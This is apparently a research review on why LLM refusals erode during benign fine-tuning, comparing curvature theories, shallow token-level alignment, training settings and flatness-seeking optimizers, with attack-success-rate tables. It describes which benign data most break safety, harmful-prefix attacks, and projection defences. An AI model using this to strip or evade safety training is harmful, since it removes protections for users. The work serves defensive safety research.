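Without a measurement, the theory leaves the original puzzle unsolved and applies it to the acceleration instead of the gradient. If there is no particular reason to expect a gradient to point into ten directions out of 7 billion, there is no reason to expect an acceleration to either. A random acceleration would also have only d/n of its squared length in those directions, on average. The theory has to explain why the new task's loss would interact with refusals in particular.

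The measurement looks feasible. The acceleration, ∇g·g, is a single product of a Hessian with a known vector, and two gradient calculations can approximate it. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) repeats such products 50 times to find the top eigenvalue for all the trainable weights of a vision-language model. The coupling strength then follows from dot products:

γ² ≈ average of (∇log π(y|x) · ∇g·g)² over refusals y

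With 100 refusals, this calculation takes about 100 more gradients and doesn't require constructing the Fisher matrix or finding its eigenvectors. The result would need to be compared with the same calculation for a random vector with the same norm as the acceleration.

Researchers could also test the quartic law by saving a model after 5, 10 and 20 updates and measuring how far its answer probabilities on harmful requests have moved from the original model's. Attack success rate would be a poor measure because thresholds distort the shape of its curve.

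Many training runs also begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero. During warm-up, the sum of the learning rates grows with the square of the number of updates, so the t² growth in loss from direct overlap would look quartic when plotted against updates. Plotting the loss against the sum of the learning rates would avoid this.

No published study seems to have run either test. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how far weights drift toward dangerous directions during benign fine-tuning. This could show the shape of the drift, but showing its cause would require measuring the acceleration separately.

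### Why refusals and not capabilities?

The three conditions apply to any skill. If fine-tuning on dialogue summaries were coupled to the sensitive directions for mathematics, mathematical ability would decline according to the same law. The theory can explain why refusals fail first only if refusals are also more strongly coupled to new tasks than capabilities are, or tolerate less damage. Springer and colleagues did not measure the Fisher spectrum or the overlap score for any capability.

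Narrow training can also degrade capabilities. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* finds that models whose weights have moved similar distances can differ greatly in how much general ability they keep. The direction in which the weights move, and not just the distance, therefore matters for capabilities as well as safety.

Guo and colleagues, who did compare refusals with a capability, also tested benign examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted weakly, and random examples. All three subsets damaged refusals to a similar degree. This fits the idea that low initial overlap gives little protection, although weak conflict isn't the same as no overlap. Springer and colleagues found a larger difference between subsets for fully fine-tuned Llama, where the selected Alpaca examples raised harmfulness to 3.70 and the random ones to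 1.76.

Guo and colleagues measured sharpening in the late layers. This supports another part of the theory, because it means a Fisher matrix calculated once at the start goes out of date.

### Would defences that project updates fail?

Several defences try to stop fine-tuning from altering whatever refusals depend on. Springer and colleagues argue that these methods protect refusals only temporarily, because curvature bends the path of training back into the sensitive directions. How far this argument applies to a defence depends on what that defence holds fixed.

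The drift theorem applies to unconstrained training. It shows that checking only the first gradient isn't enough, but many defences do more than that. If a defence removes the component along s from every update in the two-weight example, s stays at 0 however strong the coupling is. In general, projecting a fixed set of directions out of every update prevents any movement along them. Curvature coupling can't overcome such a defence, which can fail only if the sensitive directions rotate or if it protected the wrong ones from the start.

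*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes a method, vulnerable to the first of these problems, for protecting guard models, which classify requests or answers as harmful. The method finds the activation directions that best separate harmful from benign examples, then keeps them fixed throughout fine-tuning.

Updating the protected directions should help. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) gives a limit on how much one protected update of length s can change a behaviour:

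(leakage) × s + ½Hs²

where H limits how fast the behaviour's sensitivity changes as the weights move. Suppose the leakage is zero and a model travels a total distance S in N equal steps, with the protected directions recalculated at each step. The limits add up to HS²/(2N), so 100 steps allow at most a hundredth of the change that a single step of length S would. If the protected directions stay fixed from the start, small steps bring no such benefit. This supports Springer and colleagues' advice to keep tracking the sensitive directions, but it also means that first-order protection isn't bound to fail.

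The leakage depends on how many directions the defence protects. In the worst case, protecting the r most sensitive directions leaves a first-order leak as large as the sensitivity of the next most sensitive one. Protecting ten directions would therefore leave little leakage for a behaviour with ten steep directions and almost no others, but a behaviour with many moderately steep directions would need many more of them protected.

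Some defences work on activations instead, and the drift argument applies to them even less well. One is GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which Springer and colleagues give as an example of a projection defence. It restricts updates so that the activations on a set of harmful prompts don't change. If a layer receives inputs X on those prompts, its update ΔW must satisfy ΔW·X = 0. The layer's output then stays the same, so the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the model. If every update satisfies this exactly, the model's responses to those prompts can't change, no matter how far the weights move or how curved the loss is. Protection could still fail on prompts that produce different activations.

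GuardSpace kept harmfulness low in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, even when up to 20% of the fine-tuning data was unsafe. This is evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably undo safety training, at least for the lengths of training tested.

Developers could also limit the total change in the weights instead of the change at each step. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) defines a safe region as all updates δ for which ½δᵀFδ stays below a chosen value. If that value is 0.5, an update can move by up to 1 along a direction with curvature 1, but only by up to 0.1 where the curvature is 100. The limit applies to where the weights end up, so a curved path can't get around it. But the formula is a local approximation and becomes less reliable as the weights move farther.

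How quickly the sensitive directions turn in practice is unclear. Guo and colleagues found large changes in curvature after 100 examples, but *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models preserve the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content. Its method uses this shared geometry to restore safety after fine-tuning, by raising the loss on harmful inputs while maintaining performance on the new task. If the geometry is that stable, fixed protection should last longer than Springer and colleagues expect.

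Choosing the wrong directions may be a bigger problem. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, SafeLoRA takes the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, and projects a fine-tuning update onto that direction if the update differs too much from it. *AsFT* likewise steers updates along the direction of safety training. These methods keep the part of an update that lies in the alignment directions, while Springer and colleagues want to keep updates out of the sensitive directions. Both approaches make sense only if these are different directions.

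Nadaf's experiments show how a projection can fail by leaving a route to misalignment open. Blocking weight updates that wrote to an activation subspace linked to misalignment had no effect, as 26.6% of answers were misaligned with the block and 26.7% without it. Removing the same subspace from the activations throughout training lowered the rate from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf attributes the failure of similar weight edits after training to the choice of directions, which overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. If the projection left the route to misalignment open from the start, curvature need not have bent the path of training.

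## Is safety fragile because of its geometry or because of how it was taught?

Developers teach refusals late in training, from relatively few examples, and mostly in stock phrases. Any of these facts could make refusals easy to lose, even if the refusal loss were no steeper than the loss for other skills. Some researchers instead blame the later fine-tuning, either because its data resemble harmful examples or because its learning rate is too high. None of these explanations requires curvature coupling, though several could combine with sharpness to make refusals fragile.

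### Capabilities suffer too

Guo and colleagues tested three versions of two chat models: the released version, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on 10,000. They then trained each version on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. The last column gives the drop in MMLU accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Extra safety examples | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Share of MMLU lost |
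|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 10% |

Qwen lost most of its refusals but little of its general knowledge. The gap between the two losses was much smaller in Llama, where the version with the most safety training lost 60% of its refusals and 42% of its exam accuracy above guessing. A Llama model that the researchers safety-trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) fared about the same, and its attack success rate rose from 0 to 67%.

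The paper's science control is weaker than it looks. Llama scored 92.6% on the science questions as released, 90.9% after training on them, and 77.4% after the benign examples. The paper's text gives the loss as about 10%, but the drop from 90.9% to 77.4% is 13.5 points. Since the science training didn't raise the score, the control mostly tests knowledge Llama already had from earlier training stages.

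Qwen's results on MUSE-News, a test of knowledge from news articles, are a closer match for a skill taught late. The score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with training and fell to 37.9 after the benign examples, so the model kept about four-fifths of that gain. This suggests refusals are unusually fragile, but it is one result in one model, and the score measures word overlap.

Another late-taught skill behaved much more like safety. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The reviews quickly became less positive, then the decline levelled off. Models trained to give safe answers followed the same pattern when they were then trained on unsafe ones. In both tests, the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so the results don't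 show how benign fine-tuning would affect the film reviews. Nobody seems to have tested how benign fine-tuning affects trained refusals of harmless requests, which would be the closest match to safety.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers fed harmful answers to this model and to its pretrained version, then compared the probabilities the two models gave for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterward.

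The chat model's safety therefore depends largely on its answer opening with a refusal. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content 42% of the time.

They also explain how harmless data could damage refusals. Chat models learn to open helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many fine-tuning datasets start directly with the answer. Training on such data produces large gradients at the first few tokens, and the resulting changes may also affect how the model begins refusals. Most of the damage did come early in training, with the attack success rate reaching 22.1% after ten updates on dialogue summaries and only 25.5% after more than 600.

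Sharpness alone doesn't predict that protecting the first few tokens would save refusals. To test this, Qi, Panda and colleagues multiplied the usual gradient at each position by

2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the new probability of the target token divided by its probability in the original chat model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the factor is 0.02 for β = 2 but 0.89 for β = 0.1. They used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest.

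They also trained a "deepened" model on 256 harmful requests. In half the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. The table shows the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning, which was 1.5% beforehand. In the warm-up columns, the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both | Deepened model, standard training |
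|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The harmful examples best support the token-depth explanation. Warm-up did nothing there, while the constraint prevented most of the damage. When the constraint was applied equally at every position, the weak version (β = 0.1) left the attack success rate at 86.2%. The strong version (β = 2) lowered it to 0.5%, but a model trained on school mathematics under it reached only 2.1% accuracy.

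For benign data, the evidence is mixed. On dialogue summaries, the constraint alone did not help, while warm-up alone removed nearly all of the damage. The deepened model kept its refusals, but it had also received extra safety training, half of which was ordinary refusals. Guo and colleagues call their 256 extra examples "safety augmentation samples", which may refer to the same method. If so, the method failed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the version trained with those examples had a higher attack success rate after benign training than the released model.

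Standard preference training also seems to produce shallow refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly. That made the models more resistant to attacks that supply a harmful opening, which is a different test from further fine-tuning.

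### Too large a first step

The warm-up result suggests that some of the damage comes from training settings. With warm-up, the model learned to summarize just as well (scoring 51.9, compared with 51.7 without it) and kept nearly all its refusals, so learning the task didn't require losing them.

The optimizer helps explain why the first updates matter so much. Qi, Panda and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, this moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, here 0.00002. Across 7 billion weights, the step has a length of about 1.7, more than half the length of the entire Alpaca update that Chen and colleagues measured in their study of basins. A single batch sets the direction of that step, and the opening tokens have the largest gradients in the batch. Warm-up makes the step about a tenth as long.

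In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) conclude that the safety loss often comes from poor optimization choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They reduced a 16% rate of unsafe answers by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of updates more carefully.

Qi and colleagues (2023) had already found that learning rate and batch size affect how much safety is lost in fine-tuning. After one pass over Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with 15.8% of harmful requests at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, but with 46.4% at 0.00005 and a batch size of 16. Training longer at the lower rate made little difference, with compliance at 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five.

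Guo and colleagues may have chosen settings close to the worst case. They trained on 100 examples with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 20. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and at batch sizes between 10 and 20, and it levelled off at learning rates above 0.00005. The ASR of 85.7% is therefore better evidence of how much benign fine-tuning can weaken safety than of its typical effect.

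Gentler training settings don't always preserve safety, and they can make a model worse at its new task. In *DataRx* (2026), Mistral, whose refusals were the weakest to begin with, lost much of its safety even at a learning rate of 0.00002. Models trained at the higher rate generally did better on their new tasks.

Sharpness is compatible with all of this, since a steeper refusal loss makes any given learning rate more dangerous. But the warm-up result counts against the idea that learning a new task inevitably moves a model's weights along the directions that refusals depend on.

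### Which benign examples do the damage?

Some harmless examples are far more destructive than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by comparing gradients. For a small step with learning rate η, training on example z lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. If z′ is a harmful answer, a large value means that training on z makes that answer more likely. The researchers ranked benign examples by their similarity to ten harmful answers. A second ranking also subtracted their similarity to safe answers to the same requests. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked or 100 lowest-ranked examples. Dolly is another general instruction dataset.

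| Dataset and ranking | ASR, highest-ranked | ASR, lowest-ranked | ASR, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 3.8% | 13.0% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |
| Dolly, harmful minus safe | 53.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

The selected examples were mostly lists and mathematics. The second ranking separated dangerous from safe examples well on Alpaca, but on Dolly even its lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones. Ranking by similarity to harmful answers alone worked poorly, because the examples it ranked as safest were among the most damaging.

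This weakens Guo and colleagues' argument that refusals fail even without gradient conflict. One of their two methods ranks examples only by similarity to harmful gradients, an approach that had already failed in Llama 2. The examples it ranked lowest gave ASRs of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random ones. Their other method, from *Benign Samples Matter!*, gave 62% to 71%. Avoiding apparent conflict helped somewhat, but neither test shows that the chosen examples were free of it.

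If similarity alone explained the fragility, data that push neither toward nor away from refusals should leave them intact. The 3.8% result from He and colleagues doesn't quite test this, because those examples resemble safe answers more than harmful ones and may reinforce refusals. Sharpness affects how much damage a given overlap does, so the two explanations complement each other.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, varied the safety data instead. They trained Llama 2 models to refuse, using either the safety examples most similar to a later task or the least similar ones, and then fine-tuned the models on that task. After fine-tuning, the models trained on similar safety data were generally more harmful. The largest gap was 10.3 points, with harmfulness rates of 80.3% and 70.0%, in the 13-billion-weight model fine-tuned on dialogue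 summaries. However, the models trained on similar data were already more harmful before the task, by 6.3 points on average. In other settings the effect was small or irregular. With 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the task, the 7-billion-weight model had a harmfulness rate of 48.3% with similar safety data, 45.3% with dissimilar data and 56.3% with a random selection.

### Does pretraining pull the model back?

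Pretraining uses far more text than safety training. Ji and colleagues propose that this makes models "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs them. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and prove that, when a small third dataset is added, the model's fit to each original dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 100,000 times as much data as safety training, the fit to the safety data would change about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

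The theorem describes a model fitted jointly to all three datasets. Real fine-tuning no longer trains the model on the pretraining data, so the theorem doesn't show that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behavior.

To test for such a pull, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points in fine-tuning and trained each on answers from an earlier or later one. Training on the earlier model's answers gave a lower loss in every comparison, but those answers may simply be easier to predict. The effect also wasn't specific to safety. In both Llama 2 models, the gap in loss was smaller for safety data than for Alpaca.

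Their other main finding, which they call rebound, is that models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster when trained on unsafe ones. This is hard to reconcile with the spring formula, in which more safety data means a stiffer spring. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the faster loss to a stronger restoring force, created because deeper safety training takes the model farther from its pretrained state.

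With benign data, more safety training helped. Hsiung and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, using random selections of safety examples, were:

| Safety examples | Harmful answers before | After Alpaca | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| All (about 7,700) | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

After Alpaca training, the model trained on 1,000 safety examples was no safer than one trained on none. The model trained on the full set kept 23 of its original 60 points of protection. The amount of safety data clearly matters, but a larger dataset could also make refusals flatter or more confident, so this result doesn't separate the effect of data volume from that of geometry.

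Longer pretraining may also make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025; a different Springer from the lead author of the coupling theory) compared versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining. After the same kind of instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 points lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. This drop did not appear in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

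They then pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The longer a model was pretrained, the more its loss on ordinary text rose after either random noise of a fixed size or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Each model's pretraining learning rate ended at zero, so the models did not differ in their final learning rate, as saved versions from a single run can.

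These are losses of capability, so the study doesn't show that refusals become more fragile. But it does suggest a geometric explanation for one of Ji and colleagues' results. They found stronger rebound in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, and attributed it to a stronger pull from the pretraining data. Greater sensitivity to updates of the same size would look similar.

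### What ten safety examples can restore

After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples had broken the models' refusals, Guo and colleagues trained the models on ten safety examples, and the attack success rate (ASR) returned to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The team takes this as further evidence that the models still recognize harm. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviours to less influential parts of weight space without erasing them.

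Guo and colleagues' other evidence comes from starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. But Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusal openings also lowered the rate of harmful answers in the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%. A model can continue "I cannot" with a refusal through ordinary language prediction, so a drop in harmful answers after such an opening doesn't show that anything from safety training survived.

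The ten-example result needs a similar comparison. Ten examples of refusals might also teach a model with no safety training to refuse, or teach a damaged model to refuse almost everything. Guo and colleagues tested the repaired models on three exams, which wouldn't reveal excessive refusals of everyday requests. We would also expect quick recovery if refusals depended on a few steep directions, because a short update along them could restore what another short update had removed.

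*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the datasets, which is a reason for caution about fast reversals. After matching the lengths, the researchers could switch models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour repeatedly. Misalignment taught by narrow fine-tuning therefore seems fragile too, which fits the idea that any behaviour taught by late, light training is unstable.

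### How teaching could create the geometry

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the quadratic formula. The fine-tuning data largely determine how much of the weights' movement lies in sensitive directions, and the learning rate affects how far the weights move. Safety training helps set the curvature and determines how much damage a refusal can withstand before it fails. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly presents a theory in which the trade-off depends on data similarity, overlap between contexts and the shape of the safety loss.

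Shallow training could even cause the geometry, if the shared openings of refusals concentrate their curvature in a few directions, as Labunets' results suggest.

Elasticity makes the more distinctive prediction that the model should end up close to its earlier behaviour. Guo and colleagues' results on two further benchmarks partly fit this. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, extra safety training raised the refusal rate from 44.8% to 90.5%, and training on 100 benign examples then lowered it to 47.0%. On WildChat, the safety score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, then fell to 27.0. But on HEx-PHI, the same model ended with an ASR of 59.6%, far above the released model's 6.2%, so benign training must have damaged the original refusals as well as the added ones.

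Measuring the curvature of refusals in Qi, Panda and colleagues' deepened model would help separate the effect of teaching from that of geometry. If its refusals last longer but are as sharp as before, depth protects them in some way other than by flattening them. If they are also flatter, flattening refusals without deepening them would test whether flatness alone makes them last as long.

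## Do flatness-seeking optimizers protect safety from accidental damage?

Several groups have tried training for flatness directly, either during pretraining, during safety training, just after it, or during later fine-tuning. The stage matters because a flatness-seeking optimizer flattens the loss it is training on, which is the loss on ordinary text in pretraining and the loss on the new task in later fine-tuning. To flatten the refusal loss itself, developers have to use such an optimizer on safety data.

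### One update of SAM

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes where the optimizer measures the gradient. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, g, at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to θ and apply the second gradient there as an ordinary update.

The two-weight network from earlier sections shows how this leads to flatter solutions. Any pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 is a perfect solution. Suppose the model is close to (10, 0.1), where the steepest curvature is about 200, and ρ is 0.05. If the model is slightly to one side of the perfect solutions, SAM lowers w₁ by 0.15 times the learning rate. If it is slightly to the other side, SAM raises w₁ by only 0.05 times the learning rate. Over one step from each side, the changes in w₂ cancel out and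 w₁ falls by 0.1 times the learning rate, which moves the model toward flatter solutions.

So w₁ shrinks as the model bounces from side to side, and the model drifts toward (1, 1), where the curvature is 4. Ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate would stop at the first perfect solution it reached.

SAM computes two gradients per update, so it takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) moves large weights farther than small ones in the uphill step, which corrects for the rescaling problem that makes raw sharpness misleading.

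### The worst nearby point or the average one?

Yang and colleagues approximate the loss that SAM lowers, at the worst point within a distance ρ, as

L + ρ‖∇L‖ + (ρ²/2)λmax

where λmax is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. This slightly overstates the loss if the steepest slope and the steepest curvature point in different directions. The slope term also dominates when ρ is small and the model is not yet at a minimum, so SAM can spend much of its effort on reducing slope rather than curvature.

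The alternative is to train with random noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. This lowers the average loss, which is about

L + (σ²/2) × trace of the Hessian

There is no slope term, because random steps go uphill as often as downhill. Training of this kind should protect a model against random noise and plain rounding, which spread small errors over all the weights. SAM should protect it against small changes aimed in a damaging direction. Fine-tuning falls between these two kinds of change, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which method should preserve refusals better.

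### Flatter pretraining

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches in pretraining. Their optimizer, GO, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights for each training example, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Unlike SAM, it needs only one gradient calculation per example.

They pretrained copies of GPT-2 with 127 million weights on web pages from OpenWebText. One copy used ordinary AdamW, and others used GO, SAM or continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random noise. They then damaged each copy by adding noise to its weights or fine-tuning it on other data. The table shows the loss on web text for the undamaged model, after noise, and after fine-tuning on code had moved the weights by a given distance.

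| Pretraining method | Undamaged | Noise, 0.02 | Noise, 0.035 | Code, distance 1.1 | Code, distance 2.3 | Code, distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.41 | 5.04 | 7.00 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.47 | 6.62 | 4.23 | 7.25 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 5.01 | 3.21 | 3.66 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, σ = 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.30 | 3.72 | 3.81 | 6.32 | 7.87 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.52 | 3.30 | 3.71 | 5.18 |

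GO and the stronger version of SAM both greatly reduced forgetting. SAM did slightly better when the weights had moved a short distance, and GO did better when they had moved farther. The same was true for fine-tuning on general web text and on mathematics.

Dropout is a clear exception to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to random noise translates directly into resistance to fine-tuning. The dropout model withstood noise nearly as well as the GO model and much better than the SAM model. But after the longest fine-tuning on code, its loss was 7.87, close to AdamW's 8.07 and far above SAM's 5.55.

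They also treat damage from random noise as an upper limit on damage from benign fine-tuning. That can't hold for changes that move the weights the same distance. Noise of 0.035 moves these models by a distance of about 394, but fine-tuning the AdamW model on code moved it only 3.9 and did more damage.

GO's advantage can't come from shorter updates, because the comparison is at equal distances, but some of it might come from larger weights. A model can withstand noise of a fixed size by growing its weights, which makes the noise proportionally smaller. A fixed fine-tuning distance would then also be a smaller proportional change, and the table doesn't correct for this.

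The noise test roughly measures average curvature. At a noise level of 0.01, the loss rose by 0.08 for AdamW and 0.02 for GO, which by the quadratic formula implies traces of about 1,600 and 400. The experiment didn't measure the top eigenvalue, which SAM targets, so it doesn't show whether SAM lowered it. That measurement is more important because Singh and colleagues found that SAM can reduce sharpness in language models mainly through the models' output scores.

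The SAM and GO settings also aren't matched in strength. SAM's curvature penalty at ρ = 1 is half the top eigenvalue, while GO's at σ = 0.01 is 0.00005 times the trace. The two penalties are equal only if the effective rank (the trace divided by the top eigenvalue) is 10,000. The weaker SAM setting has a curvature penalty 100 times smaller than the stronger one, which may be why the weaker setting helped so little.

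In a longer run of 300,000 updates, GO ended pretraining with a slightly higher loss than AdamW (2.97 compared with 2.94). Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the loss by 0.40 for GO and 0.55 for AdamW, so GO reduced forgetting by about a quarter. GO also learned Alpaca at almost the same rate as AdamW. Before fine-tuning, GO scored a few points higher than AdamW on some other tests and a few points lower on others.

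None of these models had safety training, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about refusals. Developers would add refusals after pretraining, possibly with an ordinary optimizer, and a flat loss on web text doesn't guarantee a flat loss for a behaviour the model learns later. The models are also tiny by current standards.

### Flattening the safety loss

Yang and colleagues used SAM in safety training. Their method, ShaPO, takes the uphill step only in the 1% of neurons most closely linked to safety, which they found with the classifier described earlier. They restrict this step because they expect flattening everything would also constrain weights the model needs for unfamiliar requests. The second gradient still updates the whole model. To save time, they use it only on every fifth update and train normally in between.

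The ShaPO paper trained models on pairs of safer and less safe answers from one dataset, then tested them on four other collections of harmful requests. For Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 22.9% with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) and 1.4% with ShaPO. But Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for unreliable labels, reached 2.1% without SAM, and ShaPO's main results appear to build on it. Most of the improvement therefore came from Dr.DPO's preference loss.

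A separate comparison isolates the effect of SAM by adding it to ordinary DPO. Two judge models, MD-Judge and an NVIDIA safety model, scored the answers. "Familiar" requests come from the same dataset as the training pairs.

| Where SAM moves the weights uphill | Familiar, MD-Judge | Familiar, NVIDIA | New, MD-Judge | New, NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary DPO) | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
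| Random neurons | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All weights | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety neurons | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Applying sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to all weights lowered the attack success rate by one to two points. Restricting it to safety neurons lowered the rate by another half point to one point on new requests, but raised it by one to two points on familiar ones. The choice of neurons seems to matter, since random ones gave no benefit. But the advantage over ordinary SAM is so small that another training run could reverse it.

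A second version of ShaPO adds a reward model, which scores how safe each answer is. With ordinary DPO, the reward model alone lowered the ASR on new requests from 28.8% to 17.3%, as measured by MD-Judge. Adding SAM lowered it only slightly further, to 16.0%.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 40% of the training pairs. Both versions of ShaPO were more robust to the swaps than the other methods, and the version with the reward model did best. The reward-model version's advantage isn't good evidence for flatness, because the reward model's developers had trained it on data from the same family without the swaps, so it could supply correct information that the other methods lacked.

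Unlike most of these studies, this one reports curvature. In Llama-3-8B, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. The first drop happened without SAM, and rising model confidence could explain part of both drops.

Even at face value, the flattening is modest. Suppose refusals fail when the loss reaches a threshold τ. The distance the weights can safely move in the worst direction is then about

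√(2(τ − L)/λmax)

If the loss and the threshold stay the same, lowering the eigenvalue from 9.5 to 6.2 increases this distance by only 23%.

Smaller updates probably don't explain ShaPO's gains. ShaPO used the same learning rate and number of passes as DPO, and the gradient of a preference loss is usually larger where the model favors the preferred answer less strongly, as it does after an uphill step. ShaPO may therefore have pushed the models further toward the preferred answers than DPO did, which could lower the ASR even if flatness had no effect. Comparing models with equal training loss would test this.

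ShaPO increased the training time for Llama-3-8B from 46 minutes to 89, or 99 with the reward model. The main experiments measured only safety, so they don't show how ShaPO affected general ability. They also didn't test whether the finished models keep refusing after their weights are changed by noise, quantization or fine-tuning, and the formula above applies only to those changes. Handling new kinds of requests and wrong labels is useful, but it doesn't show that refusals would survive changes to the weights.

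### Ten extra steps after safety training

Liu and colleagues did test damaged weights. After ordinary safety training, they added a few steps of zeroth-order optimization, which uses only loss values and never computes a gradient by working backward through the network. The method picks a random direction v, measures the safety loss a short way forward and backward along it, and estimates the gradient as

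[L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

where β sets the distance. On average, this equals the gradient of the loss averaged over random noise of size β. Zeroth-order optimization is therefore closer to GO than to SAM.

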